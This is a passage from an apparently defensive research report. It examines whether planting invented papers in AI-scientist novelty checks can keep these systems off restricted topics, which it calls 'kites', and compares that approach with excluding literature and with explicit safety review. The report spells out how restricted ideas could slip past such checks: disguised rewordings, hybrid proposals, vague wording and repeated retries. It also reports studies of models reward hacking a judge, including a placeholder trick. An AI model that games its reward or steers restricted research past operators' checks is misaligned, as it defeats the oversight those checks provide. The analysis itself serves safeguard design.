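U(S) is −A(S), and z converts each score to standard deviations above or below the average candidate. Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.7. The system ranks all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms and keeps the top 300, which an LLM turns into research proposals.

The method seems to work reasonably well. By a standard measure of diversity, its 300 combinations were equivalent to about 225 completely distinct ones, compared with 198 for the best LLM choosing from the same atoms. Human raters scored its proposals as highly as those of the better of two LLMs, although they saw only ten proposals per method.

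### What planted papers would do to the ranking

In this system, a planted paper would affect both scores. If the same method were applied to kite research, a restricted topic might combine three existing atoms, such as tails, bridles and gusts. Planted papers by invented authors would raise the combination's availability, as intended. But the coherence model would also train on those papers and learn that the three atoms belong together.

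Let ΔA and ΔC be the increases in availability and coherence that result from planting, both in standard deviations. The combination falls in the ranking only if β · ΔA > (1 − β) · ΔC. Planting therefore backfires if coherence rises by more than 2.33 times as much as availability at β = 0.7, or more than 0.67 times as much at β = 0.4.

A test by Artiles and colleagues shows how these two effects balance for real papers. They built the atoms and both scores from papers published up to 2024, ranked all 1,143,135 three-atom combinations, and checked which appeared in 2025 papers. Of those that did, 299 had already appeared in exactly the same form in an earlier paper. Their results imply the following counts for these 299.

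| Weight on unavailability (β) | Previously published combinations in the top 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 of 299 |
| 0.3 | 295 |
| 0.4 | 259 |
| 0.5 | 84 |
| 0.6 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 3 |

When ranked by coherence alone, all 299 combinations were in the top 1% of candidates. This suggests that publishing a combination makes it look very coherent, which is the danger for planting. At β = 0.7, only three remained in the top 10,000, about as many as a random ranking would put there. Encouragingly, this suggests that availability can cancel out the extra coherence. However, these combinations recurred in real research and probably had substantial communities behind them, which planted papers would have to imitate.

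Papers without authors would be the worst choice, because they would raise coherence and leave availability unchanged. A few invented authors would hardly help either. Suppose the closest real profiles all have a similarity of 0.3 to the restricted combination, and invented ones have 0.9. The median of the top ten is still 0.3 with four invented authors, but it rises to 0.6 with five and 0.9 with six.

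Planting is even riskier if the vocabulary has no atom for the restricted topic, say kite tails. The clustering algorithm needs at least 15 similar statements to form an atom, and a few hundred planted abstracts would easily supply them. An LLM would then write a clear description of what the planted texts have in common, and the model that writes proposals would receive that description whenever the system selected the atom.

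Adding one atom to the 273 creates 37,128 new sets of three. The invented authors would make some of these available, but most would combine kite tails with subjects that no kite researcher works on. The system searches for any coherent sets among them, none of which would exist without the planted papers.

Here, the operator could use invented author profiles as the equivalent of a comparison-only list. The system computes author profiles after training, so the operator could add invented ones without adding papers to the corpus. They would raise the availability of the restricted combination without changing the atoms or the coherence score. This only works if all the atoms in the restricted topic are already in the vocabulary, but the sampler can't generate a topic that needs a missing atom anyway.

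### Leaving the literature out

Artiles and colleagues warn that their availability score cannot distinguish ideas that researchers have overlooked from ideas they avoid for ethical or safety reasons. In fields where results can also be used to cause harm, a search for ideas with low availability could turn up the ones that researchers avoid. Planting is meant to solve this problem by adding the missing records for topics that responsible researchers have not pursued.

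Their own remedy takes the opposite approach. It relies first on the choice of corpus, using the method only in fields where new combinations of known concepts are unlikely to do harm. They say extending it to more dangerous fields would require a dedicated safety analysis. They also recommend screening the combinations and the finished proposals before release, in addition to relying on the LLM to refuse.

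Exclusion suits this system because the system can only recombine concepts from its corpus. A missing concept cannot appear in any combination, whatever the value of β, and nobody has to write descriptions of restricted research. Exclusion also makes it easier to cover a whole field. An operator can leave out aeronautics in one decision, whereas planting requires anticipating the restricted ideas within it. However, the system then loses all the harmless research in aeronautics too.

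Exclusion works less well when a restricted topic combines harmless parts and the operator removes only the papers on the topic itself. Suppose the operator removes every paper on kites but keeps those on tethers, flexible sheets and damping. All three atoms remain in the vocabulary, but the researchers who made the combination look available are gone. The inequality now applies in reverse, so at β = 0.7, removing the papers moves the combination up the ranking unless its coherence falls by more than 2.33 times as much as its availability.

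The fall in availability might be small. Artiles and colleagues also tested the model on researchers who were absent from the training data, using combinations of atoms that these researchers had used separately but never together. Given one of these combinations, the model rated the right researcher above a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. People who work on tethers and damping may therefore make kites look somewhat available even if the corpus contains no kite papers.

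Exclusion also doesn't remove what the LLM has already learned. The model that writes the proposals was trained on far more text than the corpus contains, so it might well propose a kite if it received atoms for tethers, flexible sheets and damping. This is a good reason to screen the finished proposals. The same applies to ShinkaEvolve, where the LLM could write a restricted program without ever seeing one in the archive.

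If a system uses its reference pool only to check novelty, removing the kite papers would be a mistake because old kite ideas would then look new, so planting is the better choice. When a system also builds ideas from that pool, the operator should keep restricted material out of the texts it builds from and put planted entries only where it makes comparisons. With the method by Artiles and colleagues, that would mean leaving kite papers out of the corpus and adding at least six invented researchers who each work on tethers, flexible sheets and damping.

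## The AI Scientist's literature check and the AI co-scientist's safety review

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and academic partners that writes complete machine-learning papers, checks its ideas against published literature in a separate step. An operator could add planted entries to what that step finds without adding them to the texts the system builds from. Google's AI co-scientist also checks novelty, but it reviews safety directly as well. The claims about planting that follow are again inferred from how the systems work.

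### From idea to verdict

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes two versions of the AI Scientist. The first starts from working code that a person supplies, such as a program that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. An LLM proposes a batch of ideas, each with a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The ideas are added to an archive, and later batches are variations or extensions of the ideas already in it.

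Entries planted in this archive could become material for new ideas, as in ShinkaEvolve, so the literature check is a better place for them. In this check, an LLM searches Semantic Scholar, a public database of research papers, reads the results, and either decides whether the idea is new or searches again with a better query. According to Liu and colleagues, it can search up to ten times, and each search returns up to ten papers with their abstracts, venues, years and citation counts. The system discards an idea if the LLM decides that it is not new or has not decided after ten rounds.

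A planted entry can work here only if a search retrieves it. The LLM writes its queries from the proposed idea, so a proposal about "tethered aerofoils" leads to a search for aerofoils, and a planted abstract about kite tails may not be among the first ten results. Repeated searches help, since a later query may use plainer words.

The LLM must then read the entry, which could be one of a hundred abstracts, and it may pay little attention to an entry with no venue and no citations. It must also conclude that the planted paper addresses the same problem with the same approach. If each of the three steps succeeds 90% of the time given that the previous one did, the entry blocks the idea 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The rule about undecided cases increases that chance a little, because a planted paper that only creates doubt can still lead to a rejection.

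The second version of the AI Scientist needs no starting code. It writes proposals that resemble abstracts, searches the literature and revises the proposals in rounds of reflection. Liu and colleagues found no separate novelty check in this version. The search results only inform the related-work text, and a person chooses which idea to run. A planted entry might lead the LLM to revise a proposal or the person to choose another, but it can't trigger an automatic rejection. It might even lead the LLM to propose a restricted experiment, because the searches are also meant to identify gaps in existing knowledge, and an abstract about the length of kite tails, for example, leaves an obvious gap about their width.

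### How other checks decide

Other pipelines use quite different rules, which Liu and colleagues set out in their survey and audit.

| Check | What it compares the idea with | When it objects | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 1 | Up to 10 searches, 10 papers each | The LLM decides "not new" or reaches no decision | The system discards the idea |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 10 papers per search, sorted by citations | No fixed rule | A person picks an idea |
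| CoI-Agent | Up to 3 searches, 5 papers each | One paper is nearly identical | The system generates another idea |
| Si and colleagues | The 5 most relevant papers from several searches | Any one has the same problem and approach | The system discards the idea |
| AutoResearchClaw | Up to 5 searches, 15 papers each, plus papers found earlier | Keywords overlap too much | A person receives advice |

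CoI-Agent is difficult to influence by planting. Its check rejects an idea only if it nearly plagiarizes existing work, and an idea counts as new if the search finds nothing, so a planted entry that the query misses has no effect. The system can also retry without limit. If the check catches each version of a kite idea nine times out of ten, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

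The pipeline by Si and colleagues is more favourable to planting. After a duplicate filter cuts about 4,000 ideas to 200, a tournament ranks them without considering novelty. For the literature check, an LLM then writes one to three keyword queries, and the idea's title serves as another. The LLM scores the retrieved papers from 1 to 10 and compares the top five with the idea one at a time. A planted entry must therefore rank in the top five to have any effect, but a single match there is enough to reject the idea. The check is so strict that it also rejects most ideas that are in fact new.

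AutoResearchClaw's check is purely lexical, with no LLM judgement, and only recommends that a person proceed, differentiate the idea or abort. For their audit, Liu and colleagues turned it into a filter that rejects an idea when a score based on keywords and titles reaches 0.25 for any paper. Suppose only keywords count, and a planted entry has the keywords *kite*, *tail*, *length*, *gust* and *stability*. A proposal with the keywords *kite*, *tail*, *drag*, *gust* and *damping* shares three of seven distinct words, so it scores 0.43 and is rejected. A proposal with the keywords *tethered*, *aerofoil*, *passive*, *oscillation* and *damping* scores 0 and passes. But the filter also rejects a study of crowd safety at kite festivals, because its keywords, *kite*, *festival*, *crowd*, *safety* and *gust*, score exactly 0.25.

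### A public index or a private pool

To plant an entry in Semantic Scholar, the operator would have to publish a paper somewhere that Semantic Scholar indexes. Anyone could read it, including the people the operator least wants to inform. The paper would also affect everyone else's novelty checks, so other systems might reject sound ideas because of research that never took place. Withdrawing the paper later would not remove copies that had already been made.

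The operator could keep the planted entries in a private file. In the first version of the AI Scientist, all novelty searches go through a single function, which the operator could replace with one that searches both Semantic Scholar and the private file. The new function could reserve two of the ten search results for the closest planted entries, so they would appear even when real papers matched the query better.

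The pool would need access rules because the AI Scientist searches the literature again when it writes up its results. It queries Semantic Scholar for up to 20 rounds and writes a reason for including each citation. If it could also search the pool at this stage, a finished manuscript might cite a planted paper and explain its relevance. Only the novelty check should therefore have access to the pool, and logs that contain retrieved abstracts need the same protection. If an outside company runs the LLM, planted text also leaves the operator's computers whenever a search retrieves it. Even with all these rules, rejection messages can still reveal information about the pool.

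### The AI co-scientist's two reviews

Google's system, now called Co-Scientist, proposes hypotheses in response to a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, list five default criteria for its output: alignment with the goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. The safety criterion is that the system should not enable unsafe, unethical or harmful research. It is separate from novelty, so a new hypothesis can still fail on safety.

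The Reflection agent, an LLM acting as a peer reviewer, first reviews each hypothesis without searching the literature. It assesses correctness, quality and novelty, does a preliminary safety check, and discards unsuitable hypotheses. Those that pass get a full review, in which the agent searches the web or a private repository provided by the scientist. Planted entries could influence only the full review, because the first review relies on what the model already knows.

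A test of this agent provides some of the best evidence that retrieval can change a novelty judgement. Gottweis and colleagues gave it ideas that had already been published, which should have scored low. It rated their novelty at an average of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with search. This is encouraging for planting, but a planted entry would be a single text, while a real published idea may also appear in reviews and later papers.

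In the same test, the ideas were known to be correct, and search raised their average correctness score from 7.4 to 8.46. Planted papers might therefore make a restricted idea look less novel but also more likely to be true.

Another drawback of the private repository is that the system can also use it to generate hypotheses when the research goal refers to it. An operator could also plant entries in the tournament that ranks the system's proposals, since scientists can submit their own hypotheses there. But another agent combines top-ranked hypotheses into new ones, so a planted entry that ranked highly could become part of a new hypothesis.

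The Meta-review agent might make planting more effective because it summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a flaw that would be noted in 90% of individual reviews and then addressed in all later ones. If most reviews matched kite hypotheses to planted papers, the summary might help later reviews catch the rest and make the system less likely to propose more.

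### What is known about the safety reviews

Co-Scientist also uses classifiers to flag unethical research goals and limit the unsafe information it reveals. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement of the system's wider release, reports that the developers built these classifiers in response to internal and external safety evaluations, including independent tests of whether people could misuse the system in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. The announcement includes no success rates, so it is hard to tell how well the classifiers work.

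If a user openly asks for kite research, a classifier that screens goals can flag the request before any work begins. With planting alone, the system would generate kite hypotheses and have to reject them one by one, and any of them could get through.

SafeScientist monitors prompts, collaboration between agents and tool use, and has an ethical reviewer. Zhu and colleagues also built a benchmark of 240 high-risk scientific tasks in six domains, with 30 scientific tools and 120 tasks that test risks from using them. They tested SafeScientist against several kinds of adversarial attack, and report that it improved safety performance by 35% over traditional AI scientist frameworks without reducing the quality of its scientific output. The result is promising, but the system's developers also designed the benchmark. SciTrace repeats its safety reviews, so it could also catch research that becomes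 dangerous only after the idea has passed review.

### "Not new" and "not permitted"

When a safety reviewer rejects an idea as not permitted, the operator can count such rejections, look for mistakes and let researchers appeal. Planting mixes rejections of restricted ideas with those of ordinary duplicates. In CoI-Agent and the pipeline by Si and colleagues, the operator could separate the two afterwards, because both checks identify the paper that caused the rejection. The first version of the AI Scientist gives only a true-or-false verdict, so the operator would have to search its logs for planted titles. An outside auditor without access to the pool could not tell the two kinds of rejection apart.

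Rejecting a restricted topic as "not new" may also make a false claim about science, whereas "not permitted" would accurately describe the operator's rules. If the system repeats the false claim in a summary or manuscript, it could spread, and a researcher might abandon a permitted project because a planted paper seems to have covered it. Lu and colleagues already list inaccurate citations among the AI Scientist's common failures, so a reader who could not find a planted paper would probably assume the system had made it up. An operator who relies on planting therefore has to mislead colleagues as well as the system, or tell them about the planted papers and accept a greater risk of leaks.

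The two verdicts also affect follow-up work differently. Researchers who learn that an idea is not new usually change it until it is, and many pipelines do the same. CoI-Agent passes the matching paper and a summary of it to the model that generates the next idea. SciMON, another system in the survey by Liu and colleagues, rewrites an idea until its similarity to earlier work falls below a threshold. If a planted paper covers kites with long tails, such a system might propose kites with forked tails. This is a serious problem for planting, because the novelty check would push the system towards disguised versions of the restricted topic and parts of it that the planted papers don't cover. A verdict of "not permitted" applies to the whole topic, so changing a detail shouldn't make an idea acceptable.

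Even a novelty check that works well may let follow-up work through. Co-Scientist proposed a compound called KIRA6 as a treatment for a form of leukaemia. Its review found that others had already explored the same biological target for that disease, though not with this compound, and rated the proposal moderately novel. Experts then chose KIRA6 as one of three candidates from that run for laboratory tests. This seems sensible, since most research builds on earlier work, but it means that a planted paper about a general approach may not block a specific version of it. Liu and colleagues designed their novelty module to preserve proposals that combine an established contribution with new ones, so planting may become less effective as novelty checks improve.

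Planted papers don't block a topic when the user doesn't ask for novelty. Co-Scientist derives its settings from the research goal, including whether to propose only novel hypotheses, and it filters out non-novel ones only if the goal requires this. A user may have a good reason to waive novelty, such as replicating an earlier experiment, but a user who wanted kite research could waive it too. The planted papers would then block nothing, though they might still make the hypotheses look more credible. Safety is a separate criterion, and nothing in the paper suggests that waiving novelty also waives safety.

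### Using both

An explicit safety review is better than planting on all four points, so planting should not replace it. Planting could still be worth adding, because the two methods are likely to miss different ideas. A safety reviewer looks for signs of danger and may approve a restricted topic that seems harmless, such as kites. A novelty check with planted entries would look for kites whether or not they seem dangerous. But a safety reviewer may recognise a dangerous idea that no operator thought of planting.

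Suppose the safety review misses 10% of restricted ideas and the novelty check, with planted entries in its archive, misses 30%. If the failures are independent, 3% of restricted ideas get past both. If every idea that gets past the safety review also gets past the novelty check, 10% get past both and planting adds nothing. The true figure is probably between the two, since some disguises would work against both.

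If a topic is easy to name, such as kite research, the operator could simply tell the safety reviewer that it is off limits. This takes one sentence instead of several hundred planted abstracts. Planting is more useful when examples are easier to give than a rule, or when the operator can edit only the reference pool.

An operator who uses both should screen the goal, then review each idea for safety, and then run the novelty check with the private pool. If an idea matches a planted entry, the system should drop it without asking for a revision and record the match as a restricted topic in a protected log. This keeps the records accurate and lets the operator count the matches. The operator would also have to separate the comparison with planted entries from the novelty setting, so that it still runs when a user has waived novelty.

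## An audit of novelty checks with planted and reworded papers

The closest published test of planting is the audit by Liu and colleagues, which is also the source of the novelty-check rules described above. They placed a recent paper in a reference pool, had a model reword it as a new proposal, and recorded whether each check rejected the proposal. Then they removed the paper from the pool and ran the checks again. They were testing whether the checks recognise old ideas, and none of the topics were restricted. But a check treats a pool entry the same way whatever the operator's reason for adding it, so much of the evidence bears on planting, though applying it to restricted topics is still an inference.

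### Disguising a paper

The sources were 100 machine-learning papers that the ICML conference selected as spotlights in 2026. All appeared after March 2026, too late for the models in the audit to have seen them in training. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote four disguised versions of each abstract.

The first disguise only changes "we did" to "we propose". The second paraphrases the whole text and may share no phrase longer than four words with the original, apart from technical names. The third also gives a new motivation, reorders the contributions and drops the method's name. The fourth starts from a different problem. The instructions for it were to write a text that a hurried reader would take for unrelated work, but that an expert would recognise in a side-by-side comparison.

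If the source reported that longer tails steady a kite in gusts, the first disguise would be a proposal to test whether longer tails steady a kite. The fourth might start with energy loss in flexible structures and only later suggest a trailing strip of fabric whose length controls the drag.

The two harder disguises also had to pass a check by Sonnet 4.6 that they kept the core contribution. Each pool contained the source and up to 19 earlier papers with similar embeddings. Five pools contained only the source, and excluding them left 380 disguises of 95 papers.

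To measure false alarms, Liu and colleagues needed ideas that were new. Sonnet 4.6 generated 3,000 ideas from 30 papers published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, then looked for ideas with at least one contribution that appeared in papers published after March 2026 and none that appeared in the earlier papers. The audit used 400 of these *later-realized ideas*.

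Every check received the same proposals and pools, and could search only the pool it was given. Sonnet 4.6 made the judgements in every check except AutoResearchClaw's, which compares keywords and titles.

### With the source in and out

| Check | Disguises rejected, source in pool (of 380) | Disguises rejected, source removed (of 380) | Difference | False alarms on 400 later-realized ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
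| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 289 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 337 | 3.8% |
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 21 | 96.0% |
| AutoResearchClaw (lexical) | 85 | 0 | 85 | 0.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 78 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 245 | 39.2% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| CLAIMNOV | 367 | 18 | 349 | 1.5% |

Liu and colleagues built the CLAIMNOV module themselves. ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second version of the AI Scientist have no pass-or-fail rule, so the audit supplied one. ScholarEval's result depends heavily on that rule, since with the best possible threshold it would have caught 359 disguises.

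The difference column measures what planting adds. The proposal, the model, its instructions and the threshold stay the same and only one pool entry changes, so nearly all of the difference must come from that entry.

By this measure, planting would have almost no effect on the check by Si and colleagues. It rejected all 380 disguises with the source present and 359 with the source removed. An operator who read the reasons for rejection would probably miss this, because the check cited the source in 379 of the 380 rejections. With the source removed, it usually cited another paper instead.

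The same check can also be very lenient. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, report that it removes only about 1% of proposals in the original pipeline. There, an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compares proposals with the results of real literature searches. In the audit, which used a newer judge and pools of closely related papers, the check rejected 96% of new ideas. It is unclear which of these two changes mattered more. An operator should therefore measure the difference on the system in use rather than rely on figures from elsewhere.

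Planting would help the first version of the AI Scientist much more, but that system also rejected over half of the new ideas. CoI-Agent and CLAIMNOV look best because they caught nearly all the disguises, usually passed them once the source was removed, and raised few false alarms. The gap between them could be due to chance once the analysis allows for several disguises sharing a source and several ideas sharing a starting paper.

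### How much the wording matters

The results by level include all 400 disguises, 100 at each level.

| Disguise | AutoResearchClaw | AI Scientist, version 1 | CoI-Agent | CLAIMNOV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of voice | 90 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Full paraphrase | 0 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| New motivation and order | 0 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Different starting problem | 0 | 100 | 93 | 92 |

AutoResearchClaw's filter went from 90 catches to none at the first level of real paraphrasing, so planted entries would probably stop only near-copies in a check like this. The checks with an LLM judge lost very few catches, even at the hardest level.

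An embedding threshold also did badly. Liu and colleagues tried rejecting every proposal whose cosine similarity to the closest pool paper exceeded a set value. The share of disguises caught was 21 percentage points higher than the share of new ideas rejected, compared with 95 points for CLAIMNOV. At that 21-point gap, for example, catching 60% of disguises would mean rejecting 39% of new ideas. Two embedding models trained on scientific papers did somewhat better, at 33 and 45 points.

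Surprisingly, BM25, a standard keyword search formula that gives more weight to rare words, beat all three, reaching 57 points. It also ranked the source first in the pool for nearly every disguise in a subset of 347, while the general embedding model did so for 87%. Paraphrases often keep technical terms, and these terms may be enough to pick the right paper out of 20 but not to decide whether the match is close enough to count.

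Passing only the closest paper from the search step to an LLM judge worked much better. The judge caught 378 of the 380 disguises, made 65 rejections after the source was gone, and raised 47 false alarms on the 400 new ideas. This suggests that an operator who plants entries should use similarity to choose which entries to compare and let a judge make the decision.

### A restricted part in a new proposal

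CLAIMNOV divides a proposal into a few claims, each about a problem, a method, a resource or a result. It compares each claim with at least ten pool claims of the same type where the pool has that many, using the coverage grades from 1 to 5 described earlier. It then sorts the resulting coverages from highest to lowest and combines them into one score:

a = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

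The novelty of the claim is 1 − a. The best match has about half of the total weight, so a single planted entry can change the score far more here than in the maze, where it had a fifteenth of the weight. If ten pool claims each cover a claim about kite tails with grade 2, its novelty is 0.75. Replacing one of them with a planted claim of grade 5 lowers the novelty to about 0.375.

A stronger model then reads the claims, their matches and the matching abstracts. It rejects the proposal only if some paper addresses the same core problem with the same core approach. The claim-by-claim evidence helps prevent false alarms, which rose from 1.5% to 11.8% when the model read the eight closest abstracts instead.

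But a novelty check that judges a proposal as a whole lets restricted parts through. Liu and colleagues tested this with 100 *hybrid proposals*. To make each one, Sonnet 4.6 rewrote a later-realized idea to include the core contribution of a paper in the pool. CLAIMNOV passed 91 of the hybrids, and CoI-Agent passed 76.

A novelty check should pass these proposals because they contain new work, but a check that enforces a prohibition should not. If the borrowed contribution were restricted, 91 of 100 proposals would go ahead with it included. For example, a proposal for a new way to measure wind at high altitude could contain a complete design for a stable kite, and the check would treat the kite design as background.

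As a partial remedy, the operator could use CLAIMNOV's intermediate grades to reject any proposal in which a planted entry covers a claim with grade 4 or 5, whatever the final verdict. In the audit, the source received a 4 or 5 for 303 of 347 disguises, but the borrowed paper did so for only 13 of the 100 hybrids. The step that extracts claims can overlook the borrowed contribution or merge it with another claim, which leaves the planted entry with no claim to match.

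A stricter version of CLAIMNOV rejects a proposal if any single paper establishes its central claim. It caught all 380 disguises, but it also rejected 197 of them when the source was removed, along with 56.8% of the later-realized ideas. Those mistakes came from comparisons with ordinary papers. An operator might avoid many of those mistakes by applying the strict rule only to planted entries and the usual rule to everything else. Nobody has tested this combination. A kite that is only a small part of a proposal might also still not count as its central claim.

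### Ideas that nobody disguised

All the disguises started from the source text. A system with a private pool would normally never read the planted entries. It would reach the restricted topic independently, so its proposals would probably differ from the planted abstracts in more than wording.

The audit contains some evidence on this case. Opus 4.6 matched 837 of the 3,000 generated ideas to an earlier paper that it judged had already done the same thing. A second, more detailed labelling overruled 101 of these matches. Liu and colleagues report CLAIMNOV's verdicts on 407 of the remaining matches. It rejected 72 (18%), while the version whose judge reads the closest abstracts rejected 55%.

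These labels are less reliable than those for the disguises. Human annotators examined 15 of the matched ideas and agreed that nine already existed. CLAIMNOV, with a slightly different search setting, rejected one of the nine, and the version that reads abstracts rejected seven. Nine ideas are too few for a precise estimate, and the abstract-reading version has an advantage because Opus matched the ideas by reading the same abstracts.

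Even so, an operator should probably expect closer to 18% than to 97% from CLAIMNOV. This is the audit's most discouraging result for planting. Because of it, the version that reads abstracts may be the better choice for an operator whose main concern is to keep the system off a topic, even though it rejects more permitted ideas.

LLMs do sometimes reword existing work without being told to. Gupta and Pruthi asked experts to look for copying in 50 research documents written by LLM systems, and confirmed with the original papers' authors that 12 copied earlier work or borrowed heavily from it. Seven matched earlier methods point by point, although they had passed an automated literature check. But the models could have seen those earlier papers in training or in a literature search, whereas a private planted entry would appear in neither.

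The false-alarm figures are also uncertain, because some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct rejections. Annotators checked 45 of the later-realized ideas and confirmed only 28 as new, which implies that about 60% of the full set was new after adjusting for how the sample was chosen. CLAIMNOV rejected two of the 28 new ideas and none of the 17 old ones, so its false-alarm rate may be low partly because it rarely rejects anything that isn't a close copy.

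### Larger pools and other judges

Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools from 20 papers to about 200 for 40 of the sources. CLAIMNOV still caught all 40 disguises at the first level, but it caught 28 at the hardest level, down from 35. With a sample of 40, the true catch rate at that level could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. CoI-Agent caught 35 of the hardest disguises in the larger pools, but it also rejected eight when the source was absent from the pool, compared with one for CLAIMNOV. Including the source therefore added 27 rejections for each system.

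An operator who plants several hundred abstracts would have a pool at least this large. Searching the whole literature is harder still. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o reword 480 papers. Two LLM judges recognised about 89% of the copies when they were given the source, but only 51% and 69% when they had to find it through Semantic Scholar.

The audit also planted full abstracts of finished papers. Catch rates would presumably be lower for the vaguer entries that an operator concerned about secrecy might prefer, but no one has measured those rates. All the papers were in English and about AI, so the rates may also differ in a field like aeronautics, where the important contribution might be a shape or a measurement.

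Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the disguises and judged them, which is another reason for caution. It might be unusually likely to recognise its own rewordings, or to mistake them for new ideas. On a subset of 347 disguises, CLAIMNOV caught 96% with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, 83% with gpt-oss-120b and 88% with Llama 4 Maverick, the last two being weaker models from other developers. Planting would therefore probably still work with another judge, though less well.

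Instructions can matter more than the model. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six LLM judges on ICLR conference submissions whose reviewers had agreed about their originality, and on ideas written by an LLM. In one test, the judge had to say which of two ideas was novel, and the prompt said that human reviewers had found one of them novel. Deleting that sentence changed gpt-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs that included an LLM-written idea. The AI Scientist's novelty check also did worse than a cheap, ordinary prompt with no literature search.

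Those judges had to decide whether an idea was original at all, which seems harder than matching a proposal to a given abstract. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on the observation that LLMs detect similarity more reliably than novelty. CLAIMNOV's verdicts were also fairly stable. Repeating them changed at most four of 474, and rewording the question left the number of false alarms at six or eight out of 400.

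Planting should work better with a judge that is asked whether a proposal matches a particular entry than with one that rates novelty on a scale. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found that none of the models they tested correctly assigned an idea to the lowest novelty category. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that LLM judges rated model-generated research questions as highly novel where experts disagreed. A planted entry might lower such a judge's rating of a kite proposal, but not by enough for the proposal to be rejected.

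Even then, planted entries could unexpectedly affect permitted work. Sternlicht and colleagues describe a judge that correctly called an idea novel, but dismissed it as a direct combination of existing ingredients after receiving two papers that each presented one of its two concepts. Planted abstracts on kites could similarly lead a judge to dismiss permitted research that combines one of their concepts with something else.

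### Repeated attempts

As in the CoI-Agent example above, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts gets past a check with catch rate c is 1 − cⁿ. At CLAIMNOV's catch rate of 92% on the hardest disguises, the chance that at least one gets past is 28% with four attempts and just over 50% with nine. At 70%, the rate in the larger pools, it is 76% with four attempts.

In practice, the attempts are not independent. The check will probably give the same result when a proposal is resubmitted with nearly the same wording. In the extreme case, where the check always misses the same 8% of ideas, the chance stays at 8% regardless of the number of attempts. LLMs also tend to repeat themselves. Gupta and Pruthi found that, within a topic, the embeddings of LLM-written proposal titles were on average 0.76 times as spread out as those of human-written ones.

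The audit allows a rough check because it disguised each paper four times, once at each level. CLAIMNOV missed one, three, two and eight of the 100 disguises at each level, respectively. Between 8 and 14 of the 100 papers therefore had at least one disguise that got through, depending on how much the misses overlap. This is well below 28%, mainly because disguises at the first three levels were easier to catch.

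However, the formula underestimates the risk when a system revises an idea in response to the matching paper, as CoI-Agent does, because this feedback makes a second attempt more likely to pass than the first.

Liu and colleagues ran a small pilot of such a loop with 40 ideas, none of them restricted, generated from two starting papers. After each rejection, the generator received the reason and the cited paper, and could try up to three more times. CLAIMNOV rejected three ideas at first and made an average of 1.08 checks per accepted idea. That is about 43 checks for 40 ideas, so each of the three apparently passed on its first retry. CoI-Agent rejected one idea, which also seems to have passed on its first retry. The generator may have replaced these ideas with better ones or only reworded them, and the pilot was too small to find out which.

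### Training against a novelty reward

The pressure is greater when developers use a novelty score to train the model that generates ideas. A rejection then changes the model itself, and training can involve thousands of attempts. Liu and colleagues suggest that CLAIMNOV could serve as a training reward, and other researchers already train models to move away from earlier work.

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) describes a novelty reward based on embeddings. The system retrieves related papers, averages their cosine similarity to the idea, and converts the average into an innovation score from 0 to 10. The model earns the reward if the score exceeds 5. Averaging would weaken the effect of planted entries here, as it does in the maze. If one of ten retrieved papers is a planted entry with a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.4, the average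 rises by only 0.05, and the reward changes only if this moves the score across the threshold. Embedding thresholds did badly in the audit, so a model could presumably learn to earn this reward by changing its wording.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models to write research proposals, using a broader reward that gives equal weight to distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance to the research problem. Training raised the originality of the proposals by up to 66.2 points. In a system like this, planting could remove at most a third of the reward for a restricted proposal. Because the system averages the distance score over a proposal's four main ideas, the loss would be at most a twelfth if only one of them were restricted.

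Planted entries might even raise the rest of the reward, because the feasibility score also relies on retrieved papers and is higher for clear methods with a precedent. A planted abstract about kite tails could therefore make a kite proposal look less original but easier to carry out. Similarly, planted papers would raise both availability and coherence in the system by Artiles and colleagues.

The best evidence that models learn to exploit such judges comes from Salimi and colleagues, who rewarded similarity rather than novelty. A model received a research question and earned a reward if an LLM judge decided that its idea matched the hidden abstract of a real paper. The researchers tried more than fifty judge prompts and found many kinds of *reward hacking*, in which the model raised its reward without producing better ideas, such as by writing extremely long or vague outputs.

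In one especially clever trick, the model wrote a placeholder, such as "... the answer part ...", where the idea should have been. The judge, which could see the real abstract, filled the gap with its own version of the idea, found that it matched the abstract, and gave the reward.

A model trained to avoid matches would need different tricks, and an obvious one is to write vague proposals. A proposal to "study passive stabilisation of light structures in moving air" might match no planted abstract, and a later step in the pipeline could still turn it into a kite experiment. This is an inference, since none of these three studies trained a model against planted entries.

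Salimi and colleagues used a better judge to reduce the problem. On 177 examples that experts had labelled, 15% of the rewards from their first judge were undeserved. A system of several LLM agents that debated each case gave no undeserved rewards on the same examples. This is promising, but the examples came from earlier training runs, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle tricks that no model had yet found.

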